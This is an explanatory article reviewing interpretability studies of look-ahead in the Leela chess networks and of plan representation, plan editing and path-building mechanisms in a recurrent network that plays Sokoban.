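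In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that the probe's result alone would be very suggestive but hard to interpret. He and his colleagues tried to remove the information that the probe had found. This often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes to the activations. Their interventions show that Leela needs the information on the third move's square, but they only damage that information. The researchers have no experiment in which replacing one future move with another makes Leela change its first move to suit.

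In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a more specific edit to a newer Leela network called BT4. They split its activations into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning in chess. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. In one position, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. When the researchers copied this feature's activation to h7, as if a black rook defended the pawn, the network's probability of playing the checkmate fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The network evidently used information about a possible reply correctly. But this result comes from a single position, and a heuristic about guarded squares would produce the same effect.

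### How general the result is

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and the effects they average vary a lot even among the chosen puzzles. Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where there are any, but that some puzzles show none. He and his colleagues looked at some of these by hand and could usually explain why, though he conceded that this might not convince readers. He guesses that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that heuristics are sometimes enough to settle the move without it.

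Sacrifices are also overrepresented. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original Lichess set, the first two moves have the same target square, usually because the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it, as on g6. This is probably because Little Demon 2 is bad at finding sacrifices, so more of them passed the filter.

The effects are generally much weaker in the 17% of puzzles without a sacrifice. For L12H12 the comparison is reversed, and zeroing the single entry has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The head may have a different function in these puzzles. The study gives strong evidence about sacrifices that a weak network misses, but much less about ordinary play.

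The experiments also do not show which algorithm the network uses. As Jenner explained to Filan, the network might start with an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might take each possible first move and consider what could follow. The results do not rule out a stored multi-move pattern either. Because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, they did not test for search.

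### Up to seven moves

Cruz extended the analysis to longer lines and to positions with two good options. Because sacrifices had behaved differently, Cruz first grouped the puzzles by their moves' target squares. A group's name has one digit for each move. Each new target gets the next number, and a move to an earlier target repeats that target's number. The knight puzzle belongs to group 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. Puzzles with three different targets belong to group 123.

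The sorting confirmed that L12H12 is specialised. In group 112, patching the whole head lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73, the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles. The head mattered less in the other groups, and in groups 122 and 123 no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in five-move lines that don't.

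In longer lines, the target square of the fifth move (the player's third turn) also influenced the first move, but how much depended on the moves just before it. Cruz found the same order for the third move:

| Last three targets | What happens | Third move | Fifth move | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent moves to the player's target square, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
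| A, B, C | All three moves have different targets | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player moves to the opponent's target square | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

L12H12 behaved in much the same way. In group 11223 it carried information from the fifth move's target back to the first move's, as it does from the third move's target in group 112. This suggests that Leela applies one mechanism at different depths rather than a separate one for each. It is some evidence for a general procedure, although Cruz describes the mechanism as pattern-matching, and a few groups, such as 12334, don't fit.

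The evidence for the seventh move is thin. Cruz found 2,200 suitable puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves, but only by relaxing the filter. The weaker network could now give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and there was no condition on how obvious the opponent's reply had to be. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect in most groups. In group 1123456, where Cruz reports the probe's accuracy, the probe predicted the seventh move's square only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is probably about the limit of Leela's look-ahead. A safer conclusion is that Leela uses information about the third move in many sacrifices and about the fifth in some, and that it may use a little about the seventh.

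Cruz also looked for the opponent's moves. Patching the target squares of those moves had no strong direct effect when they differed from the player's target squares, which matches the original study. Probes could still read the opponent's squares with high accuracy, so the network does represent the opponent's reply, though nobody has shown how Leela uses it. The fourth move was harder to read than the fifth, the opposite of what one might expect if the network worked through the line one move at a time.

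### Does Leela compare two lines?

To study alternatives, Cruz needed positions in which Leela gives substantial probability to two first moves, each with its own clear continuation. Leela had to assign at least 30% to both first moves, and then at least 70% to the reply and the follow-up in each line. The first and third moves of the two lines had to have four different target squares, and the best line could not end in checkmate. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. The detailed results cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

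Cruz used corrupted positions in which the first moves of both lines, A and B, had become bad, and patched one square at a time. Damaging the target square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and vice versa. More interestingly, damaging the target square of B's *third* move often had the same effect. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one line, and Cruz reports them in plots and words without giving average sizes.

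This is fairly good evidence that Leela represents future moves from two lines in the same forward pass. If it represented only its top line, information about the third move of the other line shouldn't affect its choice. The attention head L12H12 also appeared to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, but not to a significant degree from one line to the other.

But the results don't show that Leela compares the lines by value. The move probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the others. Suppose Leela gives A and B 45% each and all other moves 10% together. If patching lowers B's raw score by 1, A rises from 45% to about 63%, although A's raw score hasn't changed. Two separate mechanisms would produce what Cruz found if each raised the score of its own first move when it detected a promising follow-up.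 The moves would then be compared only in the final step that turns scores into probabilities, which every policy network has, including one that uses only heuristics.

Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4. For each of the network's top two moves, they identified the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. The two sets overlapped by 7.05% on average, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% for random sets. In positions where BT4 clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but features for the other move by only 1.8%. They call this parallel reasoning. The result fits the idea that Leela evaluates candidate moves side by side. But the features include simple ones, such as pawn detectors, so the two sets aren't necessarily two lines of play. And since the policy head scores each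 move from its own pair of squares, even a network that never looks ahead should show some separation.

An informal experiment that Jenner described to Filan tests more directly whether the network compares alternative lines. He and his colleagues set up a few positions in which either of two first moves leads to checkmate. When they intervened on one of these moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects added together. This would happen if the network took the value of the better line. It can't be explained by move probabilities having to sum to one, because the value head doesn't choose between moves. But the network might show the same pattern without comparing lines, since an estimate already close to certain victory may barely change when it loses one of two strong reasons for it. The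 researchers never published the test because they had no reliable way to find many such positions.

Cruz also tried positions with two checkmates, but had to build them by hand because the Lichess database contained none of the required kind. In one simple example, Leela preferred neither checkmate. L12H12 still connected the squares of both lines, though weakly, and here it also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. This could be a sign of comparison between the two lines, or the head may respond to any square where checkmate is possible.

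The evidence for look-ahead along one line is therefore much stronger than the evidence for search. Cruz shows that Leela can process two lines at once, but acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. To show that Leela compares lines by value, an experiment would have to change the value of one line while leaving its moves intact, and none of these experiments does that.

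## Checking whether look-ahead decides the move

Leela represents a future move, and damaging that representation makes the correct first move less likely. However, a commenter who signs as p.b. argues that Leela may have stored whole combinations as patterns, in which case it never calculates what will happen. Sandmann and colleagues accept that Leela looks ahead, but found thousands of puzzles in which it shows the usual signs of look-ahead along the winning line and then plays a different move.

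### Patterns that span several moves

The objection first appeared in the comments on the post where Jenner and colleagues presented their results. Its example is the knight sacrifice on g6. A network could first learn that this move is often good when the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8 and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At that stage, the network would also recommend the sacrifice in some positions where the move fails. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

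Patching h4 would make such a network play worse, and a probe might well find the rook's move there. In p.b.'s view, the methods of the chess study can't distinguish this network from one that looks ahead, because both contain the same information and differ only in how they obtained it. The two would behave differently only in an unfamiliar position, such as one where a piece blocks the mate in a way that never occurred in the training games.

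Jenner replied that he saw a continuum between the two. A network might learn the rule for exactly these squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It might learn that the pawn on h7 can't really protect g6, which would also help it judge captures there by other pieces. Each step makes the rule more general, and enough steps lead to something like an algorithm. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and pointed to attention heads that perform the same function in a broad range of positions.

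To separate the two explanations, p.b. proposed a thought experiment. Suppose we train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate. We remove one type of combination from the checkmate examples but leave it in the move examples. The network then learns the right moves without learning that they lead to mate. If it looks ahead, it can follow its own moves and recognise the checkmate at the end. If it relies on patterns, it has seen no examples linking this type of combination to checkmate, and p.b. expected it to detect few or none of these mates. Jenner expected the network to detect them if the type of combination was narrow, but was less sure if it was broad. He also thought the result would depend on how much computation the two outputs share.

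### A test on composed problems

Leela's policy and value heads already allow a similar test. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, the value head should give a high probability of winning. If it chooses the move because similar moves are often good, the value head's estimate may remain uncertain. p.b. published the results of this comparison in September 2024.

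The positions came from the Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composed problems are invented positions, often designed so that the solution is hard to guess. They differ from the games Leela trained on, so stored patterns should be less useful. From 193,704 problems, p.b. removed those with invented rules and those whose solution Stockfish did not confirm, which left 54,424. In many of these, White has such a large advantage that several moves win and the challenge is to win fastest, which Leela never trained to do. The final set therefore included only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

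Leela's preferred first move was right in slightly more than half of the problems. But Leela solved deep mates more often than shallow ones, even though each extra move makes a mate harder to calculate. Its estimated probability of winning averaged about 40% for the mates it solved and about 30% for those it missed, regardless of depth. The estimate also depended heavily on material. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate fell to almost zero even in problems that Leela solved, whereas a player who had calculated the win would ignore the missing pieces.

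The result about depth is hard to interpret. As p.b. suggests, the composer of a short problem has few moves in which to be ingenious, so may begin with a more surprising one. If so, deep problems have easier first moves, and even a network that calculates a little could do better on them. Nobody claims that Leela calculates a mate in eight, since that takes 15 moves counting both players' turns, and Cruz puts the limit of its look-ahead at about seven. The short mates are more informative because a mate in two ends on the third move, where the evidence for look-ahead is strongest. Yet Leela was no more confident of winning in short mates than in long ones.

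### What a 40% chance of winning means

Jenner thought that many of the problems were too hard for Leela. It might get the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural, without finding the combination that makes it work. In that case, one would not expect the value head to predict a win, and the result would be little evidence about positions in which Leela does find the combination. His own study had used a weaker network to filter out puzzles with such easy first moves. p.b. had considered the same filter but rejected it because critics could then object that the test used only puzzles that such networks are bad at.

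Later measurements by Sandmann and colleagues give Jenner's reply some support. In Lichess puzzles filtered in the same way, Leela's mean estimated probability of winning was 63.0% for the 23,601 that it solved and 21.6% for 8,648 that it didn't, a much larger gap than the one p.b. found. The two groups may also differ in material or in other ways that affect the estimate, and the second contains only a special kind of failure, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

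They also show that a network can rank the right move first and still have a modest estimate of its chances. If the value head has learned how well the network's own policy does, its estimate for a position *s* should satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ_m π(m | s) · V(s → m)

Here π(*m* | *s*) is the probability the policy gives move *m*, and *V*(*s* → *m*) is the value of the position after that move, from the same player's perspective. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side for the puzzles that Leela failed and got a winning probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. For the solved puzzles they got 70.4%, compared with the value head's 63.0%. The value head therefore roughly reflects all the moves the policy might play, including the bad ones.

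Suppose Leela gives the right move in a composed problem a probability of 45%, enough to rank it first. If Leela would win 90% of the time after this move and never after any other, the equation gives a winning probability of about 40%, the same as p.b.'s average. Leela could therefore produce this average even if it looks ahead. But a network that had reliably calculated a forced mate would give the first move almost all of the probability. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Leela doesn't calculate composed mates reliably, but much weaker evidence about whether look-ahead contributes to its choice.

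According to p.b., the results were consistent with a network that mostly recognises patterns and occasionally benefits from look-ahead, but ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill. Jenner objected to "ruled out", though he found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

By the end of the exchange, p.b. and Jenner disagreed less than they had expected. p.b. had argued against the presence of search, which Jenner and his colleagues had never claimed to find. Both thought that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns. They still differed over whether there is a definite point at which a network replaces stored patterns with an algorithm. p.b. suggested testing this by training Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead algorithm should transfer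 to helpmates, while patterns learned from normal games should be useless. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mostly because of something closer to pattern recognition, so the experiment might not have settled their disagreement.

### Right moves that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues examined what happens to a move between the middle of the network and the output, using their version of the logit lens to get a policy after each layer. The policies' playing strength rises by 384 Elo points from the first layer to the sixth, by only 89 over the next five layers and by 1,186 over the last four. The researchers also ran the policies as bots on Lichess, where strength again rose most sharply in the last few layers.

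The network's preferred move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle, Black wins by giving check with a knight on g3. This move ranks first after layer 6, but a losing queen check ranks first after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move ranks first after layer 12. The knight check then returns to first place, with a final probability of 88%.

In other puzzles, the right move ranks first after at least one intermediate layer but not in the output. The researchers call these puzzles "forgotten". They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so that it could at least complete the combination. The 8,648 unsolved puzzles mentioned above are those that met both conditions. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

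One forgotten puzzle is a mate in two that begins with a queen capture on f1. The capture has a probability of 46% after the first layer and 88% after layer 12, but this falls to 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the output, which ranks a queen retreat to c8 higher. The 46% after the first layer is unlikely to come from look-ahead. Four queen captures share 98% of the probability there, so the early policy evidently just favours captures. A high probability for the right move in an intermediate layer is therefore not enough to show that Leela found it by look-ahead.

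Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead still supported the right move, but something else outweighed it. Patching the target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, it lowered the log odds of the right move more than 95% of patches on random squares did. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, setting the single attention entry in L12H12 to zero lowered the final probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

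The value head's estimates don't settle whether Leela had found the solution before it moved. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head estimates a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela chose. But the researchers obtained these estimates by playing each move and giving Leela the new position, which does the first step of the calculation for it. In the queen puzzle, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the capture and 99.8% after it. The high estimates therefore show only that Leela can recognise most of these wins one move later. A low estimate before the move doesn't prove that Leela had missed the win, because the value head takes its input from the last layer, where the network may already have stopped favouring the right move.

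### Steering Leela towards riskier moves

The moves that Leela forgets are mostly aggressive. In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice and about three quarters begin with a check. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

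They measured this preference with the hand-written formulas that an old version of Stockfish used to score features such as king safety and threats. For each legal move, they calculated how much the score would change, then averaged the changes using the move probabilities at a given layer:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · Δc_m

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers gave relatively more weight to moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave increasing weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

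The researchers then tried to reverse this shift. They calculated which change in Leela's activations would most increase its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and moved the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share that Leela solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. The researchers had chosen this setting without using the forgotten puzzles, and with it Leela solved 71.7% of them. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

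Since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, steering might just make Leela play more such moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each of Stockfish's concepts distinguishes these moves from others. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to be more effective for steering, with a correlation of 0.45. But steering with the opponent's threats worked better than this relation predicts, so the type of move explains only part of the effect.

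Another of their results suggests that the 71.7% overstates how often steering restores a solution Leela had already found. In the general set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those in which the right move had never ranked first after any layer. Those latter puzzles had no earlier first choice to restore, so at least part of the gain probably comes from making Leela more aggressive in puzzles where aggression is right. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that each recovered move came from a calculation this preference had suppressed. The researchers also haven't identified how the network implements the preference, and they intervened on only one network.

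### Existing, contributing and deciding

A look-ahead mechanism can exist in a network without affecting a particular move, and it can affect the move's probability without determining which move the network plays. Probes give evidence about whether the network contains information about a future move, while patching and ablation give evidence about whether that information contributes to the current move. Showing that look-ahead decides the move requires an intervention on it that makes the network play a different one. For example, if an intervention lowers the log odds of a move with 80% probability by 1.5, the move still has a probability of 47% and may well remain the first choice.

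Sandmann and colleagues counted such changes of first choice one layer before the output. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Setting the L12H12 entry to zero displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 entries together. When they also cut the corresponding entry in another head, L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control. The controls matter because the right move often led only narrowly, with a median probability of 39%, so even an irrelevant disturbance could displace it. These figures are lower bounds, since the information can travel by other routes. Look-ahead therefore decided the ranking after layer 13 in a substantial minority of these puzzles, although it didn't decide the final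 move in any of them.

This does not answer p.b.'s original objection. A stored pattern that includes the rook's move to h4 could also exist in the network, contribute to the choice of move and even decide it, and cutting the same attention entry could disable that pattern. Sandmann and colleagues describe look-ahead as an algorithm, but their tests come from the earlier study and can't establish how Leela obtained the information about future moves.

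In these positions, the final layer's changes go against the training objective. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits in the forgotten puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, gradient descent would have pushed Leela towards the solution. The final layer still adds about 600 Elo points overall. In the puzzles that Leela solves, the right move ranks first after layer 13 only 76.7% of the time, and the final layer corrects the rest.

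Leela's outer search usually corrects the mistakes too. When limited to eight positions, the full program plays the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This rises to 92.0% with 128 positions and 99.1% with 2,048. The search can correct the mistakes because, unlike the policy network alone, it reaches the position after the right move, which the value head usually evaluates well.

All of these figures come from puzzles. Jenner reports that the mechanisms he and his colleagues found are much less common in random positions. He attributes much of Leela's strength to very good decisions in normal positions, whose benefits add up over a game.

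## Reading, changing and tracing a plan in Sokoban

The chess studies don't show whether Leela calculates a future move or recognises it as part of a stored pattern. The evidence for planning is much stronger in a small network that plays Sokoban. Researchers have read the network's plan from its activations, edited the plan to send boxes along other routes, and traced much of the procedure that builds the plan to the network's weights.

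### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes a box one square by moving into it, provided the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable before most of the boxes have moved. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out, and a box against a long straight wall can only slide along it. Most of the research uses levels with four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area surrounded by walls.

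Guez and colleagues introduced the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and named it DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. "Model-free" means that it has no built-in model of the game for predicting the results of a move. Most of the later studies use DRC(3,3), which has three layers that run three times for every move. Each run is called a *tick*. The last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, so a new observation goes through nine layers of computation before the network chooses a move. The activations also carry over from one move to the next, whereas Leela starts afresh at every turn.

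The layers are convolutional, as in the Go network, and each computes 32 activations for every square of the board, one per channel. The network has only 1.29 million parameters; Leela has about 85 times as many. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their copy for two billion moves, and it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

### Better play with more time

Guez and colleagues found that the DRC could rival networks with architectures designed for planning. They also gave it *thinking steps*, in which the network receives the same observation repeatedly and the game ignores the moves it outputs. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 slightly reduced it. (In their later paper, they attribute the same gain to ten repeats of the first observation.) Guez and colleagues concluded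 from results like these that the network plans.

Extra time should help a planner, but it should also help other kinds of network. A convolution carries information only one square in each direction, so a rule such as "this passage leads nowhere" may need several ticks to affect the player's choice at the other end of the board. A network made entirely of such rules could play better after a few more ticks without containing a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that planning-like behaviour may come from other mechanisms that happen to produce it in the environments studied.

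More detailed observations of behaviour also suggest planning but don't establish it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that thinking steps help most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without them. In one such level, the network without thinking steps moves one box aside and then blocks the path of another while pushing a third. With thinking steps, it pushes the third box first and solves the level. The network evidently makes fewer hasty pushes when it has more time, but finding out whether it has worked out the later pushes requires looking inside it.

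### Reading the plan one square at a time

Bush and colleagues reasoned that a plan for Sokoban might consist of separate pieces of information about individual squares, since what happens on a square depends mainly on its neighbours. They trained probes to predict two properties of each square. The *box direction* is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, or "never" if no box will be pushed off it again. The *agent direction* is a similar label for the player's own next move at the square. Both depend on what the player does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the level had ended.

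Their smallest probes used only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. These did far better than probes that used the raw board, so the network had computed something about its future moves that wasn't easy to read from the input. Adding the eight surrounding squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores its plan for each square at that square, which makes the plan easy to display. When the researchers drew each predicted direction as an arrow, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although sometimes one was missing.

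Taufeeque and colleagues adapted these probes and tested them on much harder levels. They combined the activations of all three layers at each square, and left out the first five moves of every level because the plan was still forming. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that come true with the share of actual events it predicts. The box-direction probe scored 86.4 out of 100 and predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Half of the ordinary training levels take no more than 30 steps to solve, so the represented plan can cover an entire level.

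The plan also improves with time. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels, and the probes' accuracy rose over the 15 extra ticks. The probes' weights stayed the same, so accuracy rose because the activations came to match more closely what the player eventually did. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same, and also that the paths grew longer. This is more informative than the success rates, because it shows that the extra time changes the information that predicts later moves.

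A network without recurrence can also represent such a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a convolutional network that starts afresh at every move, and a box-direction probe on its activations scored 84.5. Its plan improved from layer to layer instead of from move to move. But this network solved only 59.4% of the more difficult levels, despite having more than twice as many parameters as the DRC.

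Bush and colleagues also saved copies of their DRC throughout the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans were easier to read gained more from thinking time. This fits the idea that thinking time helps by improving the plan, but many abilities develop together early in training, so stronger evidence has to come from changing the plan.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on squares of the short route, and the vector for the required direction to those on a square at the start of the long route. They counted a trial as a success only if the network then solved the whole level by the long route.

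The routes were for the player in 200 of the levels and for a box in the other 200. Edits to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. The edits often worked less well in earlier layers. In the first layer, they succeeded in 56.2% of the box levels, compared with 31.5% for random vectors. In the examples shown, the decoded plan also switched to the long route after a few steps, so the edit appears to change the network's plan and not just its next move.

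These levels were simple and designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to change any step of a plan in an ordinary hard level, and found that they needed a more precise edit. Let **h** be the activations at a square and **p** the probe's weights for a direction, so that **h** · **p** is the score the probe gives that direction. They chose a target score α and looked for the smallest change in the activations that reaches it:

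**h**′ = **h** + (**p** / ‖**p**‖²) · max(0, α − **h** · **p**)

Suppose **h** = (1, 2), **p** = (1, 1) and α = 7. The present score is 1 + 2 = 3, which is 4 too low. Since ‖**p**‖² = 1² + 1² = 2, the formula adds (1, 1)/2 × 4 = (2, 2), and the new activations are (3, 4), with a score of 3 + 4 = 7. If the score had already been 7 or more, the formula would have changed nothing. The method used by Bush and colleagues would add **p** itself and give (2, 3), regardless of the resulting score. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other directions to zero, so that the old plan wouldn't interfere with the new one.

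They then measured how often the edit changed the player's action as intended:

| Probe | F1 | Average success | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Only the box-direction probe has a large effect. Two of the others predict the future fairly well but barely influence it.

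The best-case column counts an attempt as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions works. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the network seemed to resist edits that would lead to an obvious dead end, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target is elsewhere. The figures don't show this, though it may be true. If each of three independent attempts succeeded 49.3% of the time, at least one would succeed in 87% of cases. The same calculation for the agent-direction probe gives about 20%, close to the 20.7% in the table. The average is therefore more informative, and it shows that about half of the attempts to redirect a box failed.

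Some failures may come from editing a single square, because the activations elsewhere still encode the old plan. In most cases, the network returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped editing, so it doesn't just carry out a stored list of moves. On a nearly empty board, for example, they steered a box for four steps, and on the fifth the network found a shorter route and followed that instead.

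The 7.1% for the agent-direction probe and the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved come from very different tests. In Bush and colleagues' designed levels, the player only had to walk to a different part of the board, and they edited several squares at every step. In ordinary levels, much of the player's movement follows from where it has to push the boxes, so the box plan can override an edit to the player's route.

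### Walking in circles

The trained player sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points for every step, so training should discourage this. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the loops are worth the penalty because they give the network more ticks to improve its plan before it makes an irreversible push.

The player made 13,702 loops in the medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the box-direction probe scored 51.1 at the start of a loop, compared with 68.1 at the same time in other levels. During loops, its score rose by 0.96 points per step, about 60% faster than the 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. But a poor plan has more room to improve, so this alone doesn't show that the player walks in circles to improve its plan.

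Replacing the loops with thinking steps is a better test. When the researchers gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. In another experiment, they replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps just as the player was about to begin it. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps. Standing still would not have been an adequate replacement if the loop had served to reach a better position or to look at something.

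They also trained versions of the network that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As this penalty was reduced, standing still replaced more of the walking, while the total number of wasted steps stayed about the same. Some loops are probably accidental, since they remained even when the network had other ways to wait. The network also does not seem to represent being in a loop, since a probe for this scored only 31.0. Training can therefore produce a habit of waiting when the plan is poor without producing anything like a decision to wait and think.

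### Levels larger than any in training

A network that had memorised patterns for an 8-by-8 area should struggle on larger boards. The DRC can't normally play on them, because its last stage only accepts the activations of a 10-by-10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with probes that read the next move at every square and a simple formula that combines the probes' outputs. The replacement predicted the right action only 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels, but it works on a board of any size.

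On a public collection of levels, the altered network solved 64 of the 484 that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, some of them three to four times the area of the training levels and with more boxes. It solved 221 of the 486 that fitted within the original size. The procedure therefore works on some boards larger than those it was trained on. The network also failed on some simple levels. In one, where the boxes only have to follow a long zigzag corridor, it succeeded on boards of up to 15 by 15 and failed on all larger ones, however many thinking steps it received.

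The later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explains this failure. The network builds a path square by square, and the signal fades as the path gets longer. Training only required the signal to last across a small board. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the signal by 1.2, without retraining, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic. The repair came from a prediction about the weights, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood part of the mechanism.

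### How the network builds a path

To find that mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the network by hand and found that they could now read the plan without a probe. Twenty channels represent future box moves. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means that a box on that square will go right. Another ten represent the player's moves, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels *path channels*. Most of the other 37 represent the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

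To check the classification, they removed the information that the channels carry over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. Doing this to the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box-movement channels redirected the player in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box-direction probe on the same best-case measure. The improvement was larger for the player's own moves, from 20.7% to 53.2%. The researchers think their earlier probes had also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

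To see how the network fills in these channels, suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target, with open floor in between. The box has to move right from its own square and from each of the next two.

The network first marks both ends of the route. The weights that process the image of the board activate the box-right channel at the box and beside the target. This step doesn't require checking whether the two ends can be connected.

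It then extends each end towards the other, using convolution kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how an activation affects neighbouring squares. One kernel extends the path forwards from the box by carrying the box-right activation one square to the right. Another extends the path backwards from the target by carrying the activation one square to the left. In this example, the two parts meet after a single extension, but longer routes take several ticks. Because the kernels reflect where a box ends up after a push, Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned model of the game, even though the network's training was model-free.

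Other kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation from, say, the box-right channel to the box-down channel. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a path tends to go straight until negative activation from a wall or target stops it.

The same kernels also remove paths that fail. In a 20-by-20 level that the researchers examined, a path grew backwards from the target to a junction, went straight on, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative activation there spread back along the path and weakened it as far as the junction. The other branch could then grow, and it led to the box. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network kept the failed path and tried to connect it straight through the wall.

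They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a path had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for moves within about the next ten steps. Negative activations in the second group also have other functions, including choosing between competing directions.

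That choice happens through mutual inhibition. If a box could go either right or down, each of the two channels reduces the other's activation at that square, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared in the activations at the first step, and one had disappeared a few ticks later. When they set the weights between the box-right and box-down channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

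The channels for distant moves don't compete in this way. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network can keep the second move in a long-term channel until the first is over, then transfer it to a short-term channel.

Finally, the network turns the plan into an action. The channels for the player's movement copy the box path, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box, and add a route from the player to that position. Four other channels pick out the move at the player's current square, and another four spread it across the board, where the final stage can use it. Editing this last group changed the action in 99.7% of cases. After each move, the new position of the player or box erases the part of the path just completed.

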